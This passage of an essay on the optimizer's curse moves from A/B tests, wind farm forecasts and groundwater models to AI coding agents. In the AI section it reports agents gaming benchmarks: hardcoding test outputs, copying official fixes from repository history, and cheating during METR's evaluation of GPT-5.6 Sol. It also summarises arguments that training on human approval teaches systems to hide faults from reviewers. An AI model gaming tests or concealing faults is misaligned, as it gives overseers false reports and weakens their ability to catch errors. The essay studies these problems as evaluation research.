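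A short trial can also miss harm that builds up. In the spiral-down example, the airline loses only 3 percent of its revenue on the first flight. A trial of any length will miss harm that it doesn't measure, such as the harm to the sick patients whom the hospital's software passed over.

### Adding up online experiments

Companies use A/B tests to try new website and app features on randomly chosen users. They often launch the features that show a statistically significant improvement and then add up the estimated gains. This total tends to be too high because a feature is more likely to pass the test when random error inflates its estimated gain. Lee and Shen (2018) address this bias in *Winner's Curse*.

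The bias is easy to calculate when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose a feature has a true effect $a$ and its test has a standard error $\sigma$. The estimate is $a + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and the company launches the feature if the estimate is above $1.96\sigma$. This happens when $Z$ is above $1.96 - a/\sigma$. Counting features that fail as contributing nothing, each test adds on average

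$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(1.96 - \frac{a}{\sigma}\right)$$

to the overstatement, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

Suppose a company tests 100 features, each of which would raise revenue by 0.1 percent, and each test has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. It launches about 17 of them. Their true effects add up to 1.7 percent, but their estimated effects add up to 4.2 percent.

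To measure the total directly, the company can withhold all the new features from a random group of users. If the effects simply add up, everyone else will bring in about 1.7 percent more revenue per person than this group. Lucky estimates don't bias the comparison, because the company did not use it to choose the features.

Besides the optimizer's curse, the held-back group might show a smaller gain because two features do the same job or because users lose interest in them. The company can separate the curse from these other causes by testing each launched feature again on new users. If the new estimates add up to 1.7 percent, the curse explains the whole gap. If they add up to 3 percent, part of the gap must come from overlapping features or fading effects.

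An exploited structural error might leave no gap between the original test results and later measurements. Suppose the company selects features by the number of clicks, and one feature puts a button where people press it by accident. New tests and the held-back group will both show the extra clicks. To find the error, the company has to compare the groups on something it did not select for, such as complaints or how many users remain after a year.

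*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper, warns that uncorrected totals can distort how a company divides resources among its teams. It recommends combining the test results with prior beliefs about how large the effects are, which removes the problem if those beliefs are accurate.

Firms that adopt a solver because its trial succeeded are subject to the same bias. If a solver's true gain is 3 percent, a trial has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and firms adopt the solver only after a statistically significant result, about a third of trials will succeed, and the successful ones will show an average gain of 5.2 percent. The published gains from adopted solvers may therefore be somewhat too high, even if the solvers are well worth having.

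### Wind farms that produce less than predicted

Before building a wind farm, developers and their consultants use models to predict how much energy it will produce. *Biases in preconstruction estimates of wind plant annual energy production* (Hammond and Simley, 2026) compared these predictions with production records from 94 wind farms, 76 of them in the United States. Six owners supplied the records, which covered 707 years of operation, typically 3.5 or 8 to 10 years per farm. Adjusted for how windy those years were, production was 6.6 to 7.4 percent below the central prediction, depending on which farms and years the researchers counted. A farm should have an even chance of exceeding that prediction, but the actual chance was about one in five.

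*An overview of wind-energy-production prediction bias, losses, and uncertainties* (Lee and Fields, 2021) cites an estimate that an error of one gigawatt-hour costs 50,000 to 70,000 euros. For a farm expected to produce 300 gigawatt-hours a year, a 7 percent shortfall would therefore cost 1 to 1.5 million euros a year.

The optimizer's curse could explain much of this. Suppose a developer assesses ten equally good sites and builds on the five with the highest predictions. If each prediction has an independent error of 7.5 percent, the average long-term uncertainty the consultants stated, the predictions for the chosen sites will be about 5.5 percent too high. The effect would be smaller in practice, because real sites differ in quality and their predictions share some errors. In a white paper announced in Reinforced Plastics' *New whitepaper download*, the company 3Tier also asked whether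 selection bias contributes to the shortfall.

A developer could check this by measuring the wind for another year at all ten sites before building. If lucky measurements are responsible, the new predictions should be lower than the old ones at the chosen sites and higher at the rejected ones.

Some of the gap is probably ordinary forecast bias. Consultants' estimates of the energy lost while turbines were out of service were too low by 1 percentage point on average, though by only 0.22 points at the median farm. Hammond and Simley added back the energy farms lost when they were ordered to reduce output, so those orders should not explain the gap. They found no meaningful difference between consultancies, so a few careless firms probably don't explain it either.

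Wind farms built nearby later may also be responsible. A turbine leaves a wake of slower air behind it, and many of the older farms probably gained neighbours that their predictions had not included. Windy places attract many developers, so a model that ignores future neighbours may overrate the sites that look best. A developer who then chose the windiest site would be exploiting a structural error. If the effect were the same at all kinds of site, it would be ordinary forecast bias. Researchers could test this by checking whether the farms with the highest predictions also lost the most output to new neighbours.

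The published shortfall may understate this effect. Hammond and Simley removed five farms because their output did not match the weather records well enough for the adjustment to work. These were the most extreme outliers, and each had either a new neighbour upwind or complex terrain. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes farms where a structural error was especially likely.

Solvers that choose turbine positions can exploit errors too. *GPU-accelerated wind farm layout search with a distilled endogenous wake model (EndoWake)* (2026) explains that a search will find and exploit small, local errors in an otherwise precise model. It cites a comparison in which the model with the most accurate predictions did not produce the layouts that performed best in a more detailed airflow simulation. A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the few layouts a solver picks. Researchers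 could measure the effect at real farms by using one model to predict the output of farms with optimized layouts and farms with turbines in plain rows, then checking which fell further short of the predictions.

A model can have an average shortfall of zero and still be unsound, because its errors may cancel. *An independent analysis of bias sources and variability* (Todd, Optis and colleagues, 2022) compared predictions that eight consultancies made from identical data on ten North American wind farms. The consultants tended to overestimate both the energy at the turbines and the losses that followed, so their final predictions were about right on average. A solver that used only the estimate of energy at the turbines would still be working with an error.

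### Returning to groundwater models

Groundwater models predict how pumping will change the water level underground. In the studies below, no solver picked the most attractive forecast, so the optimizer's curse is an unlikely cause of the models' errors. The studies show how a model can be wrong before any search exploits it.

A groundwater model of two river basins in Arizona fitted about 40 years of data up to 1964 and was then used to predict the following decade. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, checked its forecasts against 77 wells. On average, the model predicted that water levels would fall 73 feet more than they did. Konikow found that the modeller's wrong assumptions about pumping could explain the average error, but the largest pumping errors were not in the same places as the largest water-level errors. He concluded that the model probably had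 other faults, such as representing a three-dimensional system in two dimensions.

His check suggests another way to separate forecast bias from structural error, which is to rerun the old model with the inputs that actually occurred. Any remaining error can't come from a bad forecast of those inputs.

A model of the Sundre aquifer, a water-bearing layer in North Dakota, had a structural error that a solver could easily have exploited. The model predicted that leakage from the aquifer above would replace 98 to 99 percent of the water that people pumped out. According to *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota*, leakage supplied only 33 percent. Another 35 to 53 percent flowed in from the sides, and the rest came from stored water or the surrounding bedrock. The water level in observation wells fell by an average of more than 44 feet between 1976 and 1998. A solver using this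 model to plan the region's water supply would have strongly favored the Sundre aquifer, because the model predicted that pumping it would use up almost no stored water.

Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, estimates that new data overturn the basic concept behind a groundwater model in 20 to 30 percent of cases, though he describes the evidence for this figure as limited. A good fit to past data is weak evidence that the concept is right, because very different models can fit the same data. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, demonstrate this with several case histories and recommend that the field stop using the word "validation".

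Some post-audits had better results. *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* found that a model had predicted quite accurately how much water people would have to pump out to lower a shallow water table. But post-audits are rare, and USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* describes them as studies of "selected model forecasts". Some are done because of a dispute. The *Tarawa Terrace Flow and Transport Model Post-Audit* (2024), for example, examines a model of contaminated water at a US military base and is a court exhibit. The 20 to 30 percent figure may therefore not apply to groundwater models in general, let alone to models of factories or shops.

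### Which decisions get measured

Firms that allow trials are probably not typical. Zara let two academics experiment on two whole countries while some of its managers still doubted the system. A firm that is willing to do that and lets its managers compare forecasts with sales every week is likely to find more of its errors than most firms. Caro and Gallien knew of no other paper on clearance-price optimization that had measured the effect while controlling for outside factors. The closest was an earlier paper on three systems, the most successful of which raised realized income by 4 percent over the previous year.

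A firm with an unusually poor existing method also has more to gain from a solver, so trials at such firms could overstate the benefit elsewhere. Firms whose trials disappoint have less reason to publish them. Trials suit decisions that a firm makes often and can easily reverse, such as weekly prices, but a randomized trial can't compare two methods of planning a city's only new reservoir.

Wind energy gives some idea of how much selection in the published record can matter. Lee and Fields reviewed published studies and found that the average shortfall in energy output relative to predictions had been shrinking towards zero. Hammond and Simley report that the review put the shortfall at 1 to 2 percent. But when a study gave several figures for the same year, Lee and Fields used the one closest to zero to show the best available methods. Many studies also came from consultancies checking their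 own predictions, which Todd and colleagues warn may introduce selection bias. Confidential records from wind farm owners showed a shortfall of about 7 percent.

The two figures cover different farms, so selection may not explain the whole difference. An independent study by Todd and colleagues also found an average error close to zero. Still, the owners' records are the better example to follow in measuring how solvers perform. An industry association could ask its members for the result of every trial they ran in a given year, successful or not, and promise them the same anonymity.

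## Hidden and visible exploitation in AI systems

A computer program can fail within minutes, whereas the error in a wind farm's forecast takes years to appear. Researchers who study AI systems can therefore check the same work twice and count what the first check missed. Much of this research concerns coding agents, language models that write, run and edit programs over many steps. A program usually counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. Researchers who keep the program can later run stricter tests on it, and if they also keep the log, they can read how the agent produced it.

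### Programs that pass the first tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each one, an agent submits a patch (a change to the code), which counts as a solution if it passes tests from the project. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different, incorrect fix may also pass.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents against harder tests. Some of the new tests exercised code that the original ones never reached. For others, a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches, and the researchers added tests that rejected them. The harder tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8 percent. In one task, a program had to send a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so it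 passed 25 patches that would fail if the password were a number.

The estimated share of faulty patches depends heavily on how good the second check is. UTBoost, an earlier set of stricter tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, which alone would give an estimate of about 1 percent of passing patches being wrong. A third set of tests might find faults that both of the others missed.

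A second check can also reject good work. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 whose new tests required details of the official solution, and corrected them. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches. The original tests have the same weakness. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two language models, which classified 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks as having tests that require something not in the task description. A benchmark score can therefore miss correct patches as well as count wrong ones.

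Most of the faults looked reasonable. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Agents do not normally see the tests that decide their SWE-bench score, so many of these faults are probably ordinary mistakes rather than loopholes found by a search.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could see some of the tests and keep revising their programs to pass them. The 30 tasks range from a small data reader to an entire operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while a hidden set checks whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever language model they used, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely.

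Two of the programs show the difference between a conspicuous error and a subtle one. One agent had to build a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. It instead produced a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Any programmer who opened the file would have seen the problem. The other program, a database, passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Each command worked alone, but queries that combined several commands failed, so a customer who tried the commands one by one would not have noticed the error.

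Deliberate exploits like the table were rare, much less common than failures like the database's. The search that produced the table had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, just as the workshop's solver selected chairs.

The gap between the two scores shows how far a developer would overrate a program by looking only at the visible tests. It does not show how much of the problem was exploitation, because combining features is harder than building them separately, so even an agent trying its best would do worse on the hidden tests. More capable models had smaller gaps, which suggests that inability was part of the cause. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build other agents and tests the results on unseen cases, also reports work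 that looks complete but does not function.

Human reviewers can be stricter than either kind of test. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers may reject working code because it is hard to read, so a rejection does not always mean that the patch would have failed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

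### Right answers obtained the wrong way

Stricter tests cannot detect an agent that finds the official solution and copies it, because the copied code is correct and should pass any fair test. People are wrong to infer from the score that the agent could solve the problem, since it has not shown that it could. To find such cases, someone has to review the agent's log.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the logs of 3,810 runs that passed the tests on five benchmarks. One language model judged each run, a second tried to overturn the verdict, and a third settled disagreements. A run counted as a violation only if the log showed a specific shortcut, evidence that the agent took it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. In the table, a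 task counts as a violation if any of the tested model's passing attempts at it broke the rules.

| Model | Developer | Tasks passed | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0 (0%) |

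About seven in ten of the tasks that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed involved violations that the scores alone did not show. In most cases, the agent had found the official fix in the project's stored history.

The fall in the latest models is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues do not attribute it to better alignment, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the stored history or the internet. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it and so drop out of the count, but this explains little of the change at Anthropic, because Fable 5 had 24 violations on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. It also seems unlikely that the newer models just left less evidence, since an agent can hardly retrieve a stored fix without running a command that appears in its log.

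The log review's own detection rate is uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the verdicts of the language-model judges matched theirs on all 31. By the rule of three, the judges could still be wrong on nearly 10 percent of such cases. The error rate may be higher on less clear cases, since these 31 were clear enough for two people to agree on.

Other results are more favourable to the sceptic. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) set 20 programming tasks that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and reviewed 1,300 runs. In 132 of them, or 10.2 percent, the agent submitted work designed to get around the tests, and the benchmark's defences rejected all 132. If the cases were independent, the upper limit on the share of such attempts that succeed would be about 2 percent. Among models with 200 runs each, the rate of attempts ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus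 4.7 to 26 percent for GPT-5.5.

The review could count only attempts that left a trace in the log or set off an alarm, so the 10.2 percent is a lower bound. The benchmark's report gives the example of an agent that quietly fits its program to the visible tests. The database that handled one command at a time is a similar case, and its log might show no sign of dishonesty.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a developer's report on its smaller model, found four confirmed cases of reward hacking in 4,352 runs. All four came from repeated attempts at the same task, and the developer attributes them more to defects in the tasks and grading than to a deceptive strategy by the model. Reward hacking may therefore be rare where developers have closed the obvious loopholes, though this developer was auditing its own work.

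### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

How evaluators treat exploited errors can change a result by more than the difference between two generations of models. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Under METR's standard rule, which treats cheating as failure, the estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative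 long tasks. Treating cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. The 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, as it does in the other two figures. METR relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals.

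METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was open, because if OpenAI and outside evaluators could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

METR suggests a way to tell improvement from concealment. A fall in visible faults is more trustworthy if the developer has not trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent, because that training could teach the model to hide its intentions. Checking this requires access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators usually lack. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

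### When training lowers the detection rate

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a general reason to expect concealment. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that training on human approval interferes with seeing what goes wrong. In this training, people rate a system's outputs, and the system becomes more likely to produce outputs like those rated highly. This removes faults that people notice, but it also rewards faults that they overlook.

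His analogy is a software executive who pays programmers bonuses for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The programmers can fix the errors or stop the software from reporting them. The dashboard improves either way, but over time more of the customers' problems go undetected. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the bonuses reward practices that hide errors as much as practices that fix them.

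A hypothetical example shows how the detection rate can fall. At first, 80 percent of a system's outputs are sound, 15 percent are obviously faulty and 5 percent are subtly faulty. Reviewers reject 90 percent of the obvious faults, 10 percent of the subtle ones and none of the sound outputs. After each round of training, the system's mix of outputs matches the mix that reviewers approved in the previous round.

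| Rounds of training | Outputs with a fault | Outputs that reviewers reject | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 14.0% | 70% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 2.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.5% | 10% |

The training reduces faulty outputs from 20 to 4.4 percent, and almost all the remaining faults are subtle. But rejections fall about thirtyfold, so a developer who judges the training by rejections will greatly overestimate the improvement.

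The result is worse if reviewers reject 20 percent of the sound outputs, perhaps because a correct answer is less flattering or harder to follow. Each round then multiplies the ratio of subtle faults to sound work by $0.9/0.8$, or 1.125. After ten rounds, subtle faults make up about 17 percent of all outputs, up from 5 percent at the start. Real training is much more complicated, but the example shows that Wentworth's argument depends on reviewers preferring hidden faults, at least slightly, to honest work, because otherwise those faults would not become more common.

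A fixed solver does not have this effect. The workshop's solver will propose 120 chairs however often the foreman refuses, because his refusals do not affect how it searches. Analysts can produce a weak version of the effect by patching symptoms, as Dantzig did when he added caps and his menus became steadily less absurd, but somebody has to make each patch. In the recording-rate formula, the chance that anyone notices a solver's error depends mainly on the people and their checks. When training uses those people's judgements, the chance also depends on what the system has learned from them, so a detection rate measured before training may be much too high afterwards.

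Two earlier experiments measured parts of this process. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large scoring model to stand for what people really wanted and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. As a language model's outputs were optimized against a small scorer, that scorer's ratings kept rising, while the large one's rose at first and then fell. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested human reviewers directly. Training on human approval made the model more convincing but not more accurate. Reviewers accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and about 18 points on programming problems.

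The reviewers in the second experiment had only a few minutes for each answer, and both experiments used models much weaker than those of 2026, so their figures may not apply to current systems. Zhao and colleagues later looked for the same pattern in longer tasks by tracking programs as agents revised them against the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores persisted with more revision, and in some settings the largest gaps grew. Unlike the 2022 experiment, this work had agents improve a single program without retraining the language model.

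Giving agents more of the relevant tests did not reliably help either. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap for a database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a compiler grew by 25 points. Better feedback seems to help only when the agent can use it.

### Can iteration make errors easier to see?

Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since companies have always rewarded employees for making problems disappear from view and humanity has survived. He replies that organizations hide problems all the time, and that the public often hears of a serious one only after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived because people with twentieth-century abilities could not easily have wiped it out.

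This answer concedes much of the sceptic's case by granting that hidden errors have been survivable so far. The remaining disagreement is about how much damage a more capable system could do before anyone noticed. An estimate of how many problems organizations hide would strengthen the answer. Wentworth does give the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people's brains over decades. A laboratory test of the fuel would not have revealed the harm.

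In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the alignment researcher Max Harms disputes Wentworth's conclusion. He imagines an extremely cautious group trying to improve an AI system that already mostly accepts correction. He agrees with Wentworth that the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail, and he estimates about an 11 percent chance of success from rough guesses about three kinds of failure. But he denies that anyone can know in advance that it would fail.

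Harms compares the problem to finding out whether a student understands algebra. A correct answer might come from a memorized rule or a hidden device. The teacher can set harder questions, leave the room or ask for an explanation, and each test the student passes makes real understanding more likely. Similarly, developers can test a system in conditions it seems to treat as unobserved and partly inspect its internal workings. Training a system to look safe favours some faults that only look safe, but Harms points out that it also favours actual safety.

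Wentworth replied that people who rely on indirect measurements usually misunderstand what they are measuring, and may not even know whether a result should make them more or less confident. He says that fields that overcome this problem tend to have some outside source of correction, such as customers who can recognize a bad product.

The coding studies give each of them some support. Someone who trusted UTBoost would have estimated that 1 percent of patches were wrong when the share was at least fifteen times higher, which is the kind of mistake Wentworth has in mind. But other researchers built a better check within about a year and could show it was better by pointing to patches that fail.

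Luo and colleagues give a small example of iteration that worked. They repaired a benchmark task so that agents could no longer reach protected material by the route recorded in the log. The old exploit then failed, but in one of seven fresh attempts an agent found another copy of the material. The researchers removed that copy, and no agent reached the material in the next set of attempts. Their evidence comes from only three tasks, but it shows why testing a repair against the old exploit is not enough.

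Iteration is most likely to improve visibility if developers keep at least one check out of training. In the calculation above, a separate audit of randomly chosen outputs would have found that 4.4 percent were still faulty after three rounds, even though reviewers rejected only 0.5 percent. If the developer used the audit's results for training, the system could learn to satisfy the auditors too, and the audit would gradually become less informative. Developers therefore have to choose between using a check to improve the system and using it to measure the system, or else keep creating new checks.

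### Systems that would fail earlier tests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They respond to the fear that a powerful AI system will cause a catastrophe by taking a command too literally. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings before an organization lets it make important decisions. A system that interprets commands "over-literally or lacks common sense would fail these earlier tests."

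"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. This is a good argument about conspicuous errors. An organization would have to ignore a lot of bizarre behaviour before it put such a robot in charge of anything important, and each stage of testing makes that less likely.

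As worded, the argument covers only systems that misunderstand commands or lack common sense. It does not cover a system that understands both the command and the test but learns to pass the test in some way other than following the command. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception separately, as an engineering problem that developers must address before and during use, and they expect advances in AI to help detect it. They also discuss systems that pursue a badly chosen score, such as a boat-racing program that circled the same targets to collect points and never finished the race. They expect such systems to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real-world situations.

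The argument is hardest to apply to subtle errors that involve no deception. A user would not at first notice anything wrong with how the database from *SpecBench* handled its instructions. An early test can catch such a fault only if it includes the right combination of commands and somebody notices that the result is wrong.

Success in a less demanding setting may also be weak evidence about a more demanding one. The workshop's model with no limit on table tops gave the right plan until the owner hired another worker. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the worst gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so tasks of similar size could have quite different gaps. Still, a company that tested an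 agent only on small programs would tend to overestimate how well it would do on large ones.

Besides early tests, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of important decisions, with financial controls and safety rules as further protection. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their view that control can be enough without alignment. These protections would also miss the same errors if a manager, an auditor and a regulator all checked only that the tests had passed.

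Narayanan and Kapoor also recognize that the public record is selective. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures, draws on news reports, so it contains the failures that journalists learned about and chose to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring how people use AI and requiring reports of harmful events. These reports would add failures that never made the news, but only ones that somebody had noticed.
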